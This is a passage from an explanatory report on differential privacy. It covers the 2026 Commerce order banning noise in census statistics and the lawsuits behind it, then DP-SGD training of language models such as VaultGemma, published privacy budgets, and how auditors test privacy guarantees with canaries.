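Alabama sued in March 2021, while the Bureau was still testing its settings. The state argued that federal law entitles it to the real counts for redistricting, not deliberately altered ones. The Bureau's defence included the re-identification figures that Ruggles and others later disputed. In June a three-judge federal court refused to block the system. It found the complaint about differential privacy premature, because the Bureau had not yet released the data and nobody could show what harm the noise would do. Alabama eventually dropped the case, according to the June 2026 NPR report *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, carried by Michigan Public, and states drew their districts from the noisy data.

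The second challenge came more than four years later, in September 2025, when two Republican youth groups in Florida and their presidents sued. Byron Donalds, a Florida congressman, joined them in November. America First Legal, a law group co-founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, brought the case. The plaintiffs challenged differential privacy and group quarters imputation, which the Bureau had used to estimate the population of dormitories and nursing homes that lacked a count. They wanted a new 2020 census report without either method, and a ban on both in the 2030 census.

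Their claim that the two methods had cost Florida two House seats could not be true of differential privacy, because seats depend on the state totals, and the Bureau added no noise to those. They based the claim on the Bureau's own follow-up survey, which estimated that the census had undercounted the state by about 3.48%.

In *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida did not decide this point because the plaintiffs had sued too late. The court held that they had four years to sue, starting when the Bureau used the methods. The Bureau must have finished using them by 12 August 2021, when it released the redistricting data, so the deadline was 12 August 2025 at the latest. The plaintiffs filed 34 days after that. In a footnote, the judges expressly left open whether the plaintiffs had shown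 any link between the methods and the harm they claimed.

The judges let the plaintiffs file a new complaint. They did so two weeks later, dropping differential privacy and challenging only imputation. On 7 July the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the new complaint for good. It found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires an injury that a court can trace to the defendant and remedy, and that the claims were still too late.

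The plaintiffs appealed directly to the Supreme Court, as the 1997 law authorizing such suits allows. The Trump administration opposes the appeal. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* asks the justices to uphold the dismissal and raises two questions: whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation and whether they sued in time. The latest docket entry in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026), No. 26-205, dated 28 October, lists the case for the justices' conference on 13 November. Since differential privacy is no longer part of the case, a reversal would not settle the method's legality either.

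In a separate opinion in February, Judge Merryday, one of the Florida judges, described how a court might reach the merits. He argued that Congress had meant these suits mainly for the years before a census, when the Bureau can still change its plans, and he thought the Bureau's published plan for 2030 was probably already open to challenge. The Department banned the method before anyone brought such a case.

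### What the order contains

The order applies to all statistical products released by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces the national economic accounts. It sorts methods for protecting confidential data into three ranked categories.

| Category | The order's definition | The order's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Publishing less detail, for example through rounding, grouping or ranges | Preferred for all products |
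| Suppression | Expressly redacting certain values | Last resort, if the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability |
| Noise infusion | Modifying a dataset by adding random values to certain entries | Never |

The order does not use the words "differential privacy", and it does not set a maximum error for published figures or a maximum risk for respondents. The Department of Commerce made the policy subject to existing law, so Title 13 and its confidentiality clause still bind the Bureau, which now has fewer methods for meeting that duty.

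The Census Bureau reads the definition of noise infusion broadly. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, a Bureau post from August 2026, acting director George Cook counts both record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) as noise infusion. A narrow reading would not cover swapping, which moves real records between places and adds no random values to them. Under the broad reading, the Bureau could not repeat any census since 1990 with the protection it used at the time, and the methods it has left are close to those it had in 1980.

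The ban concerns what the Bureau publishes as official statistics. It does not affect data already published, such as the 2020 census, and the Bureau can keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. Cook also explains that outside researchers who work with confidential data in the Bureau's secure research centres may still use other methods in their own reports. Bureau staff may do the same in journal articles and working papers if they add a disclaimer.

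### The Department's reasons

According to the order, the Department's primary objective is to give the public accurate and objective information, and any use of noise is inconsistent with its policies. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion—even when not mandated by law" had undermined confidence in the Department's products and cast doubt on their integrity. NPR asked for examples of such use and got no reply. Cook says more mildly that the noise led to concerns that the statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. He calls the order "a positive shift", though he accepts that it involves trade-offs and can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups.

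The argument for coarsening is reasonable. If the census counted 23 people in a block, a table that reports "20 to 29" is true, while adding noise might produce a false count of 27. Anyone can see what a range leaves out, but understanding noise takes some statistics. Noise can also produce impossible numbers, and a town clerk who finds one in a census table has reason to distrust the rest of it.

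But coarsening also loses information, and the loss can be just as large. If block totals were spread evenly between multiples of 20, rounding each to the nearest 20 would put it off by five people on average, close to the TopDown Algorithm's average block error of 4.9. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), by the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), argues that in many cases modern methods produce more accurate data than rounding does.

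Coarsening also gives up the formal guarantee. Rounding always produces the same output from the same data, so some pair of datasets that differ in one record will always give different tables, and no finite ε can satisfy the definition of differential privacy for that pair. In the terms of the 2020 system, every coarsened statistic is an invariant. This does not in itself make the statistic dangerous, but it means the Bureau has no running total of privacy loss and has to judge each new table against all the others it has published.

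Those judgements are hard because anyone can subtract one table from another. Suppose the Bureau publishes exact counts only for areas with at least 1,000 people. A school district has 1,204 residents, and a legislative district that covers the same area except for one house has 1,200. Both pass the threshold, but subtracting one count from the other shows that four people live in the house. If the tables include age and race, subtraction reveals those too. To prevent this, the Bureau must limit the areas it publishes counts for, or round the counts heavily enough to obscure the differences. But mapmakers need block counts without heavy rounding, because they combine blocks in ways the Bureau cannot predict.

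The Bureau also could not reissue its 2010 tables without swapping, because outsiders could then reconstruct the true records from them instead of the swapped ones.

### Delays and plans for 2030

The order first disrupted the American Community Survey (ACS), which asks a sample of households each year about income, education, commuting and other subjects. The survey is the only source of local estimates for most of its 40-plus topics. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had not yet set a release date for the 2025 one-year estimates, because it was assessing the order's effect and looking for methods that complied. It eventually scheduled the release for 29 October, about seven weeks later in the year than the previous release date of 11 September (Census Bureau, 2025).

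One-year estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a supplementary set of tables. Smaller places depend on estimates that pool five years of answers. On 4 December the Census Bureau said it was working to release the 2021–2025 estimates in January 2027.

Cook's post sets out what the Bureau plans for its main products:

| Product | Plan under the order |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | New research agenda, with a demonstration product for public comment in mid-2027 |
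| American Community Survey | Gradual change of methods, complete by 2029 |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | Search for an alternative to noise |
| Employment data built from state records | Noise continues where agreements with states require it, until the parties update them |

Most of the Bureau's economic indicators already rely on suppression, so the order hardly affects them. BEA applied the policy within a week, in its 10 June release on foreign direct investment.

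Users should have well over two years to examine demonstration data before the 2030 census, whereas the Bureau published its first demonstration data for 2020 less than six months before census day. But John Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as chief scientist, told NPR that the plans for redistricting data "will have to be completely redesigned" and that coarsening is bound to reduce the detail drastically. When NPR asked whether some political mapmakers might find such data unusable, he answered that most probably would. Abowd has an obvious stake in the system he built, but the subtraction problem gives him a good reason to expect this.

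Small areas could lose the most data. Beth Jarosz, APDU's vice president, told NPR that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 people. It also warns that schools, which plan using counts by single year of age, might get only five- or ten-year age groups. Local officials could apply to use the confidential records in a secure research centre, but APDU doubts that rural governments have the staff or money to do so.

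In August, Bureau leaders told a statistics conference in Boston that they were not discontinuing any data products, according to Data Foundation's *Understanding the Department of Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance Order 216-26*. The same month, Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported that officials had conceded the ban would make some data impossible to publish. Both statements can be true, because the Bureau can keep a product while publishing fewer tables or covering larger geographic areas. A later administration could revoke the order before 2030, but the Bureau would by then have lost years of preparation for the methods it had planned to use.

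### The objections

The first complaint was about procedure. The Department issued the order without a public comment period and put it into effect the same day. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls this highly unusual because the order overrides the statistical agencies' technical expertise, and reports no known precedent. Cook writes that the Bureau gave the Department "technical guidance", but neither has said which alternatives they compared.

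The second complaint was about substance. In a joint statement in June 2026, the Population Association of America and four other data organisations predicted that the order would lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both (PAA, 2026). APDU accepts that the Department may legitimately choose to put accuracy first. It objects that the order restricts methods instead, reducing what the Bureau can publish with no guarantee that the remaining figures will be more accurate.

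The ACS delay then widened the opposition well beyond statisticians. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 4 September asking him to resolve the problem. The signatories included the American Statistical Association, the National Association of Counties, the National Association of Home Builders and Meals on Wheels America. Howard Fienberg, co-director of The Census Project, said the Department had managed to offend "both privacy advocates and data users at the same time".

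APDU adds that even critics of the 2020 methods are worried, and links to a post by Jan Vink, the Cornell researcher who found the misaligned housing tables in 2022. These critics had wanted less noise, or noise in different places, but few had asked for the Bureau to be barred from adding any.

Some opponents also suspect the Department's motive. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that the order could reduce the race and ethnicity data available. APDU cites press reports that the government has used the order as a reason not to collect some demographic information at all in 2030. Meanwhile, the White House budget office was reviewing proposals to add a citizenship question and to classify noncitizens as nonresidents. This doesn't prove that the Department banned noise for political reasons, but it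 published no analysis of the decision, so people had little other evidence of its reasons.

### Why users stopped trusting the numbers

The Department presents the order as a way to restore confidence, so it matters why confidence fell. In *Differential Perspectives* (2022), danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy argue that the Bureau and its users held different beliefs about what census data are. Bureau staff know that a census count results from many decisions, such as how to fill in missing answers and which duplicates to remove, while many users treat the published count as a plain fact. The two researchers call this picture of precise, neutral numbers a "statistical imaginary", and they think the Bureau had helped to sustain it for decades by publishing counts down to the last person. Differential privacy undermined the picture because the Bureau announced in advance that the numbers would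 contain error. If they are right, better software and clearer explanations would not have been enough to restore trust, because people needed to understand the numbers differently.

The title of boyd's 2026 book, *Data Are Made, Not Found*, expresses the same idea. In *Counted*, the transcript of a Harvard panel with both researchers, Hardy (2026) describes the book as a story of the civil servants who produce the census, increasingly under duress.

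Some of what happened fits this account. Users largely ignored the errors that swapping caused in counts by race, which the Bureau kept secret, but protested when it disclosed errors of similar size. The Florida plaintiffs even blamed differential privacy for a state total that contained no noise.

A simpler explanation is that users objected to real problems and heard about them too late. Errors in block totals were new, and the detailed tables were fewer and came out later than in 2010. The Bureau settled the privacy budget for the redistricting data only two months before releasing the data. Most complaints were requests for better figures on particular places or subjects, and the Bureau responded with changes that reduced the errors. People who could not accept any uncertainty would have had no reason to ask for a larger privacy budget.

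Data users' organisations opposed the 2026 order forbidding the Bureau to publish altered figures, because they would rather have detailed figures with some error than exact figures for large areas. This suggests that professional users cared more about the practical effects on their data than about being able to regard the counts as perfect. Their opposition may also have had other causes, since the order delayed data they needed and was issued without consultation.

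The account by boyd and Sarathy better explains the objections of the politicians and officials. Alabama, in claiming a right to the "real" counts, treated any noise as wrong in itself, and so did Eichamer in the remark about integrity. If the Department had been worried mainly about the size of the errors, it could have set a limit and let the Bureau choose the method.

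## What formal privacy claims do developers make about trained models?

A developer that trains an AI model with differential privacy can promise, as the Census Bureau does, that one record in the training data can change the odds of anything the model reveals only by a bounded factor. The main public example is VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in September 2025 with an ε of 2. That is far below the census's 17 to 20, but each protected record is a stretch of text rather than a person, and one person's details can appear in many stretches. Other developers make a narrower claim that covers only a final round of training on private data, not the web text the model learned from first.

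### How DP-SGD works

A neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error on them. The list of these effects is called the gradient, and the training program uses it to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Ordinary training doesn't limit how much one unusual example can change the parameters, so the model may memorise it.

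Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, sets such a limit. The program repeats the first four of these steps throughout training:

1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training examples enters independently with probability B/N, so the batch contains B examples on average.
2. Calculate a separate gradient gᵢ for each example, and shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
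3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by B, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from the parameters θ.
5. After T updates, total the privacy loss.

As a formula, one update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) · [ Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σC·z ]

where the sum runs over the batch and z is a list of independent draws from the standard bell curve. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. Clipping does the job that sensitivity did in the census. Adding or removing one example can change the sum by at most C, so noise of a known size can hide it. Random sampling hides it further, because an attacker doesn't know which batches the example was in.

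| Setting | Effect on ε of raising it | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | Falls | Updates become less accurate |
| Average batch size B | Rises | The noise is spread over more examples |
| Number of updates T | Rises | The model has longer to learn |
| Clipping limit C | None, because the noise grows with it | Less distortion from clipping, but more noise |
| Number of examples N | Falls | More data to learn from |

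Adding up the ε of every update would give a total too large to be useful, so developers use software that tracks the privacy loss over the whole run, much as Su and colleagues did for the census noise. Because differential privacy is immune to post-processing, people can query the trained model as often as they like with no further privacy loss.

The noise in each averaged update is proportional to σ/B, so a developer can often get a better model at the same ε by using much larger batches and a somewhat larger σ. This takes a lot of computing power. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size, batch size and number of updates. The best choice is usually a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would use without differential privacy.

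### VaultGemma

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe the model in the technical report *VaultGemma*. It has 1 billion parameters, and Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the data it had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. That data contained 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly English web pages, code and science articles. The noise multiplier was 0.614, and each of the 100,000 updates used a batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training ran on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips and processed 53 trillion tokens in total, or about four passes through the data. The team doesn't say how long the run took or what it cost.

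The stated guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for one sequence. An ε of 2 caps the change in odds at a factor of 7.4. The δ is less strict than it looks. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences (N), so 1/N is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and δ is slightly above that instead of well below it. This doesn't mean the model publishes a sequence at random, as the deliberately bad procedure did. With the same noise, a stricter δ would have meant a somewhat higher ε.

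The guarantee does not cover one component, the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The team reused a tokenizer that Google had built without differential privacy. Its list of 256,000 tokens is somewhat like a census invariant, but it probably reveals little, because a string normally has to be common to get its own token.

The privacy protection cost the model a good deal of ability:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no DP | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, no DP (2019) |
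|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA: everyday social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| ARC-Easy: school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA: recalling facts | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. This overstates the private model's performance on HellaSwag. The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of private training, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and different training data.

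VaultGemma still seems to be the largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha still cited it as proof that differential privacy works at production scale.

### What protecting a sequence leaves out

Suppose Alice once posted her phone number on a forum. The number appears in one sequence, so the guarantee covers it. If 100 business directories also list her number, it appears in about 100 sequences, and each counts as a separate record under the guarantee. The same applies to a long medical history that the training software splits into several sequences, or to everything one person has written online. Google's sampling also added repeats, because a document could enter the data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately.

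The published settings allow a rough estimate of how fast the protection fades. As with the census success rates, the attacker knows all the other data and starts with a 50% chance of being right. Here, the attacker has to decide from the noisy updates whether the model trained on all the sequences that contain a certain fact or on none of them.

| Sequences that contain the fact | ε by simple addition | Attacker's highest success rate |
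|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% |
| 7 | 14 | 57% |
| 30 | 60 | 76% |
| 100 | 200 | 99% |

(The success rate is Φ(km/2), where k is the number of sequences and m = (B/N)·√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), or about 0.047. This treats the total privacy loss as a bell curve, so the figures are approximate.)

Protection is excellent for a fact that appears once, and much better than an ε of 2 suggests, because ε describes a very rare event here, as it did in the census. There is almost no protection for a fact that appears 100 times. These rates are for detecting that a fact was in the data, which is easier than getting the model to recite it. But *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, reports that VaultGemma completed 7.6% of a set of often-repeated passages word for word, whereas Google had found no memorisation in its own sample.

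In Google's blog post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) openly explain that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in a single sequence but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They add that protecting each user would be better wherever developers can tell which data belong to whom. Google DeepMind is less careful on its product page, where it advertises that VaultGemma "helps ensure privacy compliance". Privacy law protects people, and nobody can infer from a guarantee about sequences how well it protects any particular person.

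Web text may have no good unit of privacy. Other people wrote much of what the web reveals about Alice, so even a guarantee that grouped text by author would not protect it. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue that differential privacy rests on assumptions too narrow for natural language, and that developers should train language models only on text written for public use.

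### Private fine-tuning on top of public data

Many developers start from a model already trained on web data without privacy protection, then use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on the private records. This greatly improves accuracy. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, report that on ImageNet, a test of sorting photos into 1,000 categories, models trained privately from scratch reach about 39% accuracy at an ε of 8, while one pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at an ε of 1. For language models, *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses from private fine-tuning.

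Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless object to calling the result private. They imagine a company that takes GPT-2, an early language model trained on web pages, and fine-tunes it on customers' messages with an ε of 0.1. A customer, Peter W., starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model fills in the right digits. The company can truthfully answer that its guarantee covers only the messages, and that the number came from a document Peter W. put online years ago. Peter W. is a real person whose number GPT-2 had memorised. GPT-2 had also trained on a transcript of a private online chat whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had posted it.

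In census terms, the developer has treated the whole pretraining set as an invariant, although web text contains a lot of information that the people it describes never agreed to publish. Tramèr and colleagues feared that people harmed in this way would lose trust in differential privacy even where an organisation applies it to all of its data, as in the US census.

They also doubted that the gains in accuracy would carry over to sensitive data. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and then "privately" learn CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures whose ten categories all appear in ImageNet. Thaker, Setlur and colleagues responded in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* by testing tasks that the pretrained model could not already do. It scored 51.2% on detecting tumours in images of lymph nodes, which is about chance. Starting from the pretrained model still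 beat private training from scratch, by up to 4 percentage points on the tumours and by far more on two sets of satellite images.

This is a good answer about usefulness, but it does not address the privacy objection. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues accept that objection and give it as a reason for training VaultGemma privately from the start. In a 2024 interview with AIhub, Kamath suggested that developers stop sorting data into just "public" and "private".

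Pretraining may also weaken the protection of the fine-tuning data in practice. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tried to detect which records a model had been fine-tuned on, using a score where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. At an ε of 8, their strongest attack averaged 0.78 when the private data resembled the pretraining data and 0.73 when they did not. This pattern did not hold in every case, and it reversed when the researchers fine-tuned only the model's last layer. Some scores were also higher than the theory allows. At an ε of 0.1, no attack should average above about 0.55, but the average was 0.75 for full fine-tuning on data that resembled the pretraining data. Either the software did not deliver the stated ε, or the attack detected something other than leakage.

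### Comparing published budgets

The longest series of published privacy budgets for AI models comes from Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, which learns to predict the next word from what people type. Its unit of privacy is a device, so everything one phone contributes counts as a single record. Repeating a secret in 50 messages on the same phone therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee, but a secret that many people type on their own phones gets less protection.

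Google Research announced a Spanish-language model with a privacy budget (ρ) of 0.81 in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022), and said it knew of no earlier production neural network trained directly on users' data with a formal guarantee. Daly, Xiao and colleagues cut the budget for an English-language model from 0.641, for the version then in use, to 0.215 in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026). In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one and corrected its suggestions about as often.

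Better scheduling made much of this possible. The old system used whichever phones were charging and on Wi-Fi, so one phone could contribute up to eight times in 5,000 rounds of training. The new one collects encrypted data and then spreads it evenly, which lowers the maximum to three. For a target ρ of 0.232, the new schedule cut the required noise multiplier from 9.54 to 5.16.

| System | Published budget | Unit of privacy | Highest success rate, starting from 50% |
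|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 census, redistricting data | ρ = 2.63 | One person's record | 87% |
| Gboard, Spanish (2022) | ρ = 0.81 | One device | 74% |
| Gboard, English, previous version | ρ = 0.641 | One device | 71% |
| Gboard, English (2026) | ρ = 0.215 | One device | 63% |
| Gboard, finding new words | ε = ln 3 | One device, per week | 75% each week |
| VaultGemma | ε = 2, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,024 tokens of text | About 51% |

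The last column puts different privacy parameters on one scale, but it can't adjust for the different units being protected. VaultGemma has the lowest figure, but its unit is probably the least relevant to someone who wants to know whether a model has learned about them. The definitions of neighbouring datasets differ too. The census guarantee covers replacing one record with any other, while VaultGemma's covers replacing a sequence with a blank, which is roughly half as demanding. Gboard comes closest to guaranteeing privacy for individual people, but the new system has so far trained only models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

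The privacy budget in Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* covers data analysis, not a trained model, and it resets every week. By simple addition, the weekly budgets for a phone that took part all year would total an ε of 57.

Apple provided a starker example of the same problem when it announced differential privacy for its devices in 2016 without publishing its settings. In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the software on a Mac and found that each item a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2, but that the daily total could reach 16, with a new allowance each day. Apple added noise on the device, so the guarantee held even against Apple itself, which is harder to achieve than Google's version. But users could not know how weak the limit was until outsiders examined the software.

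### Who pays for the noise?

The gap on TriviaQA suggests that private models are especially bad at remembering facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* by having models write encyclopedia articles and checking each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50% to 51% for three non-private Gemma models. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though all of these Wikipedia articles were created after its training ended.

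Fine-tuning showed a smaller effect. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter model on new Wikipedia articles, including some about recent AI products. On the AI topics, its accuracy was 37.7% without differential privacy, 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so training at an ε of 8 produced no measurable gain on these topics.

Some of this loss is intended, since preventing a model from memorising rare secrets also prevents it from memorising rare facts. But the models made something up instead of leaving the fact out. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong answers more likely. Language models are usually judged by how well they predict text, which can hide this problem. On many topics, the private model predicted the text better than the non-private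 one but got fewer facts right.

They also taught a small model invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that it saw once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn even those it saw 60 times per pass. A model would need fewer repetitions in a run like VaultGemma's, where huge batches reduce the effect of the noise, but the experiment shows why privately trained models learn common facts better than rare ones.

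The same mechanism works against small groups of people. If only a few examples in a batch come from speakers of a minority dialect, their combined effect on the model is small, but the noise stays the same size. Clipping makes this worse because examples that the model handles badly tend to have large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that image and text models trained with DP-SGD lost the most accuracy on groups with few examples, including people with darker skin. Google's published benchmarks for VaultGemma don't separate results by dialect or demographic group, so they can't show whether its losses follow the same pattern.

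## How can an outsider test a model's privacy guarantee?

An outsider can test a privacy guarantee by trying to break it. In a privacy audit, the auditor plants a distinctive record, called a canary, in the training data and then tries to tell from the finished model whether the canary was there. Differential privacy limits how often anyone can get this right, so an auditor who beats the limit has refuted the claim. Audits have exposed many errors in software that came with a privacy proof. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, found 13 privacy violations in a review of 12 open-source libraries. But an audit cannot confirm a guarantee, and the basic test has almost no chance of refuting a claim as weak as the census's ε of nearly 20.

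### From detection rates to ε

Suppose an auditor trains a model many times, sometimes with the canary in the data and sometimes without it. After each run, the auditor uses a fixed rule to answer "present" or "absent" based on the model. A common rule is to answer "present" if the model's error on the canary is below a threshold, because models usually have lower error on examples they have trained on.

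The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of "present" answers when the canary was in the data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share when it was not. The two training sets differ in one record, so the definition of differential privacy applies to them directly:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Rearranging gives a lower bound on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The same argument works for the answer "absent", so *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) calculates both bounds and takes the larger. The argument holds for any rule, however clever, because differential privacy is immune to post-processing. A proof therefore gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the audit's bound is higher, the proof, the software or the audit contains a mistake.

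### An example with 1,000 trials

In this hypothetical case, a developer claims an ε of 2 and a δ of 1 in 100,000. The auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it.

| | "Present" answers | Observed rate | 97.5% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 models with the canary | 300 | 30% | At least 27.2% |
| 1,000 models without it | 20 | 2% | At most 3.07% |

The observed rates suggest an ε of ln(0.30/0.02), or 2.7. But some of the gap could be luck, so the auditor uses the least favourable rates that are still plausible. The limits in the last column come from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard calculation for proportions, and both hold together with at least 95% confidence. They give

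ε ≥ ln((0.272 − 0.00001) / 0.0307) ≈ 2.18

This refutes the claim of 2 but would not refute a claim of 2.5, even though the observed rates suggest a value above 2.5. The attack missed the canary 70% of the time, but an attack that misses often can still refute a guarantee if its "present" answers are very rarely wrong.

The auditor has to choose the canary and the threshold before the runs used as evidence. Anyone who tries many attacks and reports the best one will eventually find an apparent violation by chance. *Canaries in the Bank* allows a 5% chance of error across 20 confidence limits, four for each of five canaries. An equal split would leave 0.25% for each limit.

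### Why weak claims are so hard to refute

Even if the attack is perfect and the auditor never answers "present" in n runs without the canary, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3/n, because an event with that probability has a 5% chance of not happening in n tries. The true positive rate cannot exceed 1, so the auditor can demonstrate an ε of at most about ln(n/3). With 1,000 runs, this limit is 5.8, even if the software adds no noise.

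To refute a claimed ε, then, an auditor needs at least 3e^ε runs without a single false positive:

| Claimed ε | Minimum runs without the canary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 22 |
| 4 | 164 |
| 8 | About 8,900 |
| 19.61 (2020 census redistricting data) | About 1 billion |

A developer who claimed an ε of 20 could add no noise at all and still pass this test. Weak guarantees are therefore harder to check, in addition to being less protective. Strict claims are much easier to refute in principle, but testing them requires repeated training, which is affordable only for small models. One training run of VaultGemma used 2,048 chips, and few outsiders could pay for 22 such runs.

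### Assuming a bell curve

Auditors can get more from the same runs if they assume that the leak has the shape Gaussian noise would give it. Under this assumption, telling the two training sets apart is like deciding whether a number came from a standard bell curve or from the same curve shifted by a distance μ. The detection rates then give a bound on μ:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability. *SnapAudit* (2025), a study of auditing methods for language models, converts μ back to ε by finding the smallest ε that keeps the following quantity below the target δ:

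Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

The confidence limits in the worked example give a μ of 1.26 and an ε of about 5.7, compared with an ε of 2.18 from the basic test. The difference comes entirely from the bell curve assumption. The most revealing outputs are so rare that 1,000 runs seldom produce one, so their frequency is estimated from the curve.

This method can test even the census's privacy budget. A ρ of 2.63 corresponds to a μ of 2.29, which limits an attack's success rate to at most 87%. An attack that was right 90% of the time over 1,000 runs with the canary and 1,000 without would refute the guarantee.

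That conclusion depends on the assumption of a bell curve, and leakage from faulty software may not follow one. A program that failed to add noise once in a million runs would look fine. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that estimates of μ stay fairly stable as the threshold changes, except at the extremes. This supports the assumption for typical outputs, but the extremes determine ε when δ is tiny.

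### Many canaries in one run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to avoid repeated training. Their audit has five steps:

1. Prepare a large number of canaries and toss a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give each canary a score, such as how much training reduced the model's error on it.
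4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring were not, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Compare the number of correct guesses with the most that the claimed ε allows.

If δ is zero, each guess has at most an e^ε/(1 + e^ε) probability of being right, which is 73% for an ε of 1, 88% for 2 and 98.2% for 4. The guesses may not be independent, because all the canaries affect the same model, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the total number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given number than if each guess were independently right with that maximum probability.

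One audit of an image classifier trained with a claimed ε of 4 measured an ε of at least 1.8. To get this result, the auditor had to see the model after every update (white-box access), not only the final model (black-box access).

One-run audits take much less computing, but the number of guesses still limits the ε they can demonstrate. If all r guesses are correct, an auditor can demonstrate an ε of about ln(r/3), so refuting the census's ε would take about a billion correct guesses. Canaries also interfere with one another. *UniAud* (2025) notes that one-run methods lose power as the number of canaries grows. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues went back to repeated training in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) because they found one-run audits too imprecise.

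Better canaries recover some of the lost power. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses an automated search to design them and reports bounds several times higher than earlier bounds. The improvement was less consistent at an ε of 1, where the noise hides most of the signal.

### Audits of language models

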